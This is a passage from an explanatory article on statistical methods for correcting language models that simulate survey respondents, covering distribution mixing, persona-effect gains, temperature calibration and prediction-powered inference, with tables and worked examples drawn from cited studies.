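The shortfall is how far the model's top answer trails the leading option in the mixture, and it is 0 when that answer leads. A higher λ gives more weight to keeping the model's top answer in the lead. The fitted weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.89 and averaged about 0.45, so most mixtures were much narrower than the 0.07 example. Using the smallest weight that keeps the model's top answer in the lead on each question would usually stay closer to the stated percentages.

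Liu and colleagues tested the method with six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The questions covered contested issues in the United States, international opinion and people's interest in particular books. The distance for the behaviour distribution is calculated from the paper's combined scores.

| Average over six models and three surveys | Same top answer as the model's behaviour | Total variation from people |
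|---|---|---|
| Behaviour distribution | 100% | 51% |
| Stated distribution | 71.6% | 28.8% |
| Mixture | 95.6% | 33.8% |

### A correction to the description, not the model

The mixture changes only how a researcher describes the model, not the answers the assistant gives. It is also a somewhat worse description of people than the stated percentages alone.

Liu and colleagues prefer the mixture because they score each distribution by its agreement with the model's top answer minus its distance from people's answers, weighting both equally. Few users need both, since someone estimating public opinion gains nothing from agreement with the model, and someone auditing an assistant can report its behaviour directly. Keeping the model's top answer also does not make the estimate more accurate. On the World Values Survey, the top options in the behaviour and stated distributions were about equally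 close to people's most common answer.

The mixture reproduced the spread of people's answers well. On a scale where 0 means that every answer falls on one option and 1 means that answers are split equally among the options, people scored 0.75, the behaviour distribution 0.32, the stated distribution 0.85 and the mixture 0.73. But the mixture was further from people's answers than the stated distribution was, so its answers were often about as spread out as people's, though distributed differently among the options.

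The strongest argument for mixing comes from comparisons between countries. When Olmo 3.1 32B wasn't given a country, the percentages it stated matched the United States' answers best and Mongolia's second best. Mongolians' answers are spread fairly evenly across the options, and so are the model's stated percentages. Equal shares for every option would have scored 0.863 out of 1 for similarity to Mongolia, close to the model's 0.888. With the mixture, Mongolia fell to tenth place.

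The researchers also compared each model's similarity to 11 countries with its knowledge of everyday life there. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the correlation was higher when similarity was calculated from the mixture than from the stated distribution. This supports the new ranking only if models tend to answer opinion questions like people in the countries they can describe accurately, which is doubtful. A model could describe Ethiopian food and holidays accurately without answering political questions as Ethiopians do.

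### Measuring the effect of one attribute

Simulating a population also requires the right differences between groups, which assistants often exaggerate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much a single attribute changes a model's answer. They gave the model two prompts that differed only in that attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and compared its log odds of choosing option A over option B:

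persona effect = log odds of A with one value of the attribute − log odds of A with the other

If the model chooses A with 60 percent probability when answering as a risk-tolerant person and 40 percent when answering as a cautious one, the log odds are 0.405 and −0.405, and the persona effect is 0.81.

The study covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers predicted each effect after post-training by multiplying the effect before it by a number they call a gain. They compared using one gain for everything with using 171, one for each attribute in each of three areas: opinions, decisions and social judgements. A single gain would mean that post-training had changed the model's responsiveness to every attribute by the same factor.

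Training affected attributes differently. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 effects but reduced the influence of gender in all three areas. The separate gains predicted Olmo 3's answers to new questions slightly better than a single gain, reducing the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. Of the other six pairs, only Qwen 2.5 showed a clear improvement once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the gains.

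### Why corrections rarely carry over

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the gains measured from one model's responses to age or religion could be applied to another model. They did this in all 42 directions between their seven pairs, keeping the borrowed pattern of gains and adjusting only its overall strength to the new pair. In 40 of the 42 cases, the predictions were worse than those from a single gain fitted to the new pair. Adding a second adjustable number removed the significant losses but gave no significant improvement over the single gain.

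The overall strength of persona effects is easy to estimate for any new model, so borrowing gains from another model helps only if the differences between attributes also carry over. In these models they mostly did not. Two sets of gains can correlate highly even when these differences don't carry over, if the correlation is calculated without first subtracting each set's average. For example, if the gains for age and religion are 1.1 and 0.9 in one model and 0.9 and 1.1 in another, this correlation is 0.98, although the attributes are in opposite order. A single gain of 1 for both attributes would predict the second model better than the gains borrowed from the first. When Zhou and colleagues compared gains from differently worded prompts, such correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, but subtracting the averages reduced them to between 0.15 and 0.63.

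Rewording the prompt can therefore make a correction out of date even if the model stays the same. The table shows how well persona effects measured with one wording predicted those measured with another. A score of 1 means the prediction was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than assuming that the attributes have no effect.

| Post-trained model | Old effects unchanged | Rescaled by one number | Gains relearned for each attribute and area |
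|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |

Rescaling repaired most of the damage in Qwen3 but did not help Olmo 3. In all six models tested, relearning the gains worked better than reusing the old ones unchanged. Changing only the example questions in the prompt or the persona's country mattered less, and the old gains often remained useful.

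This is a practical problem because researchers introduce personas in many ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine kinds of persona prompt in five open-weight assistants. The models wrote less stereotyped self-descriptions when the prompt presented a person's attributes as interview answers, or implied them with a name such as "Ms. Garcia", than when it named the group directly. In the model that matched people best, the interview format also reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's survey answers and people's from about 0.14 to 0.12. A correction fitted to prompts such as "You are a Hispanic woman" may not work for interview-style prompts.

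Relearning the gains takes no human respondents, but with 64 questions per attribute, Zhou and colleagues' recommended method needs about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models. The method predicts only how the model will respond to an attribute, which may differ from how people with that attribute answer.

### What temperature calibration can repair

A model can identify a group's most common answer and still assign it far too much probability. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on one option in 88 percent of cases. The model was good at identifying the majority opinion, but its answer distributions were further from people's than random answers were.

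Temperature calibration makes such probabilities less extreme. It is the adjustment that Meister and colleagues used to flatten GPT-4's answers. For a question with two options, it divides the log odds by a number *T*:

calibrated log odds = original log odds / *T*

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 99 percent when answering as a young person and 90 percent when answering as an old person. With *T* = 4, these become 76 and 63 percent. If 60 percent of young people and 70 percent of old people actually choose A, both figures are much closer to the truth, but the groups are still in the wrong order. No positive value of *T* can change that order, because the same division applies to both groups.

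Zhou and colleagues found both results in US survey data. They measured errors with cross-entropy, which rises when a model gives low probability to answers that people often choose. On questions where they compared age groups and sexes, cross-entropy was 1.26 higher for the post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 than for its base version. The difference disappeared after they used people's answers to fit one temperature to each version, so most of the harm post-training did to these survey answers was overconfidence. Calibrating on 32 questions worked almost as well as using all 84.

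The order of the groups was a larger problem. The researchers identified 141 differences between groups, such as married and unmarried people, that were clear in half of the survey respondents. The other half showed the same direction for 95 percent of these differences. The post-trained models got the direction right for only 57 to 70 percent, compared with an average of 50 percent for guessing. For three of the seven models, the result could not be distinguished from guessing.

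The base models did about as badly, at 54 to 70 percent, so the assistant's character is unlikely to be the main cause. Post-training changed the result significantly only in Llama 3.1, where it helped. On the same group of survey topics, a 50–50 guess had a penalty of 0.693, and a perfect match would have had a penalty of 0.582. The calibrated models had penalties of 0.661 to 0.680, so they closed at most 29 percent of the gap between guessing and a perfect match.

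A fitted temperature carries over better than a pattern of gains, but not to every model. Temperatures fitted on some waves of the survey worked almost as well on others. But using a base model's temperature for its post-trained version raised the penalty by about 0.04 in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Liu and colleagues' mixing weights also worked on surveys other than the one used to fit them, as long as the model stayed the same. A correction with only one number to fit is less likely to depend on the details of a particular survey.

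### Correcting an average with a human sample

Human answers to the survey question itself can correct errors that rescaling cannot. In prediction-powered inference, a researcher puts the question to a small sample of people and has the model predict their answers from characteristics such as age and education. The model also predicts answers for a much larger set of people whose characteristics are known but who have not answered the question. The researcher then subtracts the model's average error in the sample:

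corrected figure = model's average for the large set − (model's average for the sample − people's average in the sample)

Suppose the model predicts 62 percent support for a policy in the large set and 60 percent in the sample, where actual support is 50 percent. The model's figure for the sample is 10 points too high, so the corrected figure is 62 − (60 − 50) = 52 percent.

The same calculation can be written as 50 + (62 − 60). This starts from people's own answers and adds two points because, according to the model, the sample contains slightly fewer supporters than the population. Any shift that affects both of the model's figures equally cancels out, so the result would still be 52 if both were 20 points higher.

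*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that this cancellation works because the model's averages for the sample and for the large set estimate the same population value. The two groups must therefore represent the same population, if necessary after weighting. An error measured among online volunteers, for example, may not apply to a whole country. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, add that both data sets must record people's characteristics in compatible ways. The researcher must also use the same model and prompt for both, and must not have trained the model on the sampled answers.

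Even when these conditions hold, the correction is right only on average. In a sample of 100 people, a figure of 50 percent has a standard error of 5 points, and a model that predicts individual answers poorly will hardly reduce that error.

### Why checking a model on other questions is not enough

Many researchers instead check that a model matches people on some questions and then trust it on others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this heuristic validation in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They consider it useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming a claim about people, because it doesn't guarantee that the model's errors on a new question will be small or harmless.

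Wu and Bodhwani showed that a model can match a whole population and still be wrong about the groups within it. Even highly accurate answers can distort a comparison if the errors differ between groups. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate. Using the labels without correction biased an estimate by roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

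Correcting the overall average does not fix this problem for groups. An average error of 10 points could come from an error of 20 points in one half of the population and none in the other. Subtracting 10 points from both halves would correct the total but leave each half off by 10 points. Researchers can estimate the error separately for each group if the sample includes enough people from each one.

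### How much the model adds

The human sample alone already gives an unbiased estimate, so the model is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. This depends on how well it predicts the differences between people's answers. If the model explains a share *R*² of their variance and the large set is big enough, Wei and Zhu show that

effective sample size ≈ number of people interviewed / (1 − *R*²)

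An *R*² of 0.10 makes 1,000 interviews as informative as about 1,110, and an *R*² of 0.40 would make them as informative as about 1,670.

A character that shifts every answer by the same amount therefore does no harm, because the shift cancels out. The model can become useless, however, if its character narrows the answers. Ziaei's survey-trained model, for example, gave every simulated respondent the same answer about wife-beating. Its average would be the same for the sample and the large set, so the corrected figure would be the average among the people interviewed.

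A model that exaggerates differences between people can even make the estimate less precise. A later version of the method, called PPI++, therefore weights the model's contribution. In the example, the corrected figure becomes 50 + weight × (62 − 60). The researcher chooses the weight that gives the most precise estimate. If the weight is 0, the model's answers don't affect the estimate.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* that it was often best to give the model's answers a weight of 0. This was true for 26 of 68 questions when GPT-4o simulated individual Americans in a study of economic behaviour, and for 40 of 133 when Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated respondents to a political survey. Gemini often gave nearly uniform answers on vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, so it helped least on some of the most divisive questions.

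When the same number of people answered every question, the correction reduced the mean squared error by only 3.6 percent in the first study and 1.5 percent in the second. The reductions rose to 11.4 and 10.5 percent when the researchers assigned more people to questions where they expected the model to leave more uncertainty. They predicted that uncertainty from earlier questions that both people and the model had answered. Under their rule, a question with four times as much remaining variance gets twice as many respondents. Some of the improvement may have little to do with the model, since statisticians have long assigned more respondents to questions on which people's answers vary more.

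Other studies have found similarly modest gains. Wei and Zhu tested 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, using census data for the large set. When estimating averages, conventional statistical models trained on survey data raised the effective sample size by about 7 to 12 percent, and language models raised it by less. Gains were generally larger for health outcomes than for opinions. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment on moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have.

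Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have interviewed enough people to estimate the model's error would do just as well with the interviews alone. The interviews are often enough, because a 10 percent gain from adding the model's answers rarely changes a conclusion, though it could still be worthwhile in a large survey where each interview is expensive. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal minimum number of people to interview. The number depends on factors such as how much their answers vary and which subgroup the researcher is studying.

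Which method to use depends on the error and on whether the researcher wants to describe the model or the public:

| Method | What it needs | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing the behaviour and stated distributions | Token probabilities and stated percentages, plus some human answers to set λ | Stated percentages that favour an option the model would not choose | The model's own answers, including wrong ones |
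| Relearning persona effects | Thousands of new prompts for each model or wording | Outdated predictions of how an attribute changes the model's answers | Differences between the model and people |
| Temperature calibration | Token probabilities and people's answers to a few dozen questions | Overconfidence | Groups in the wrong order |
| Correction with a human sample | People's answers to the same question, and a larger data set on the same population | Bias in an overall average | Errors in individual answers and in groups with few sampled people |
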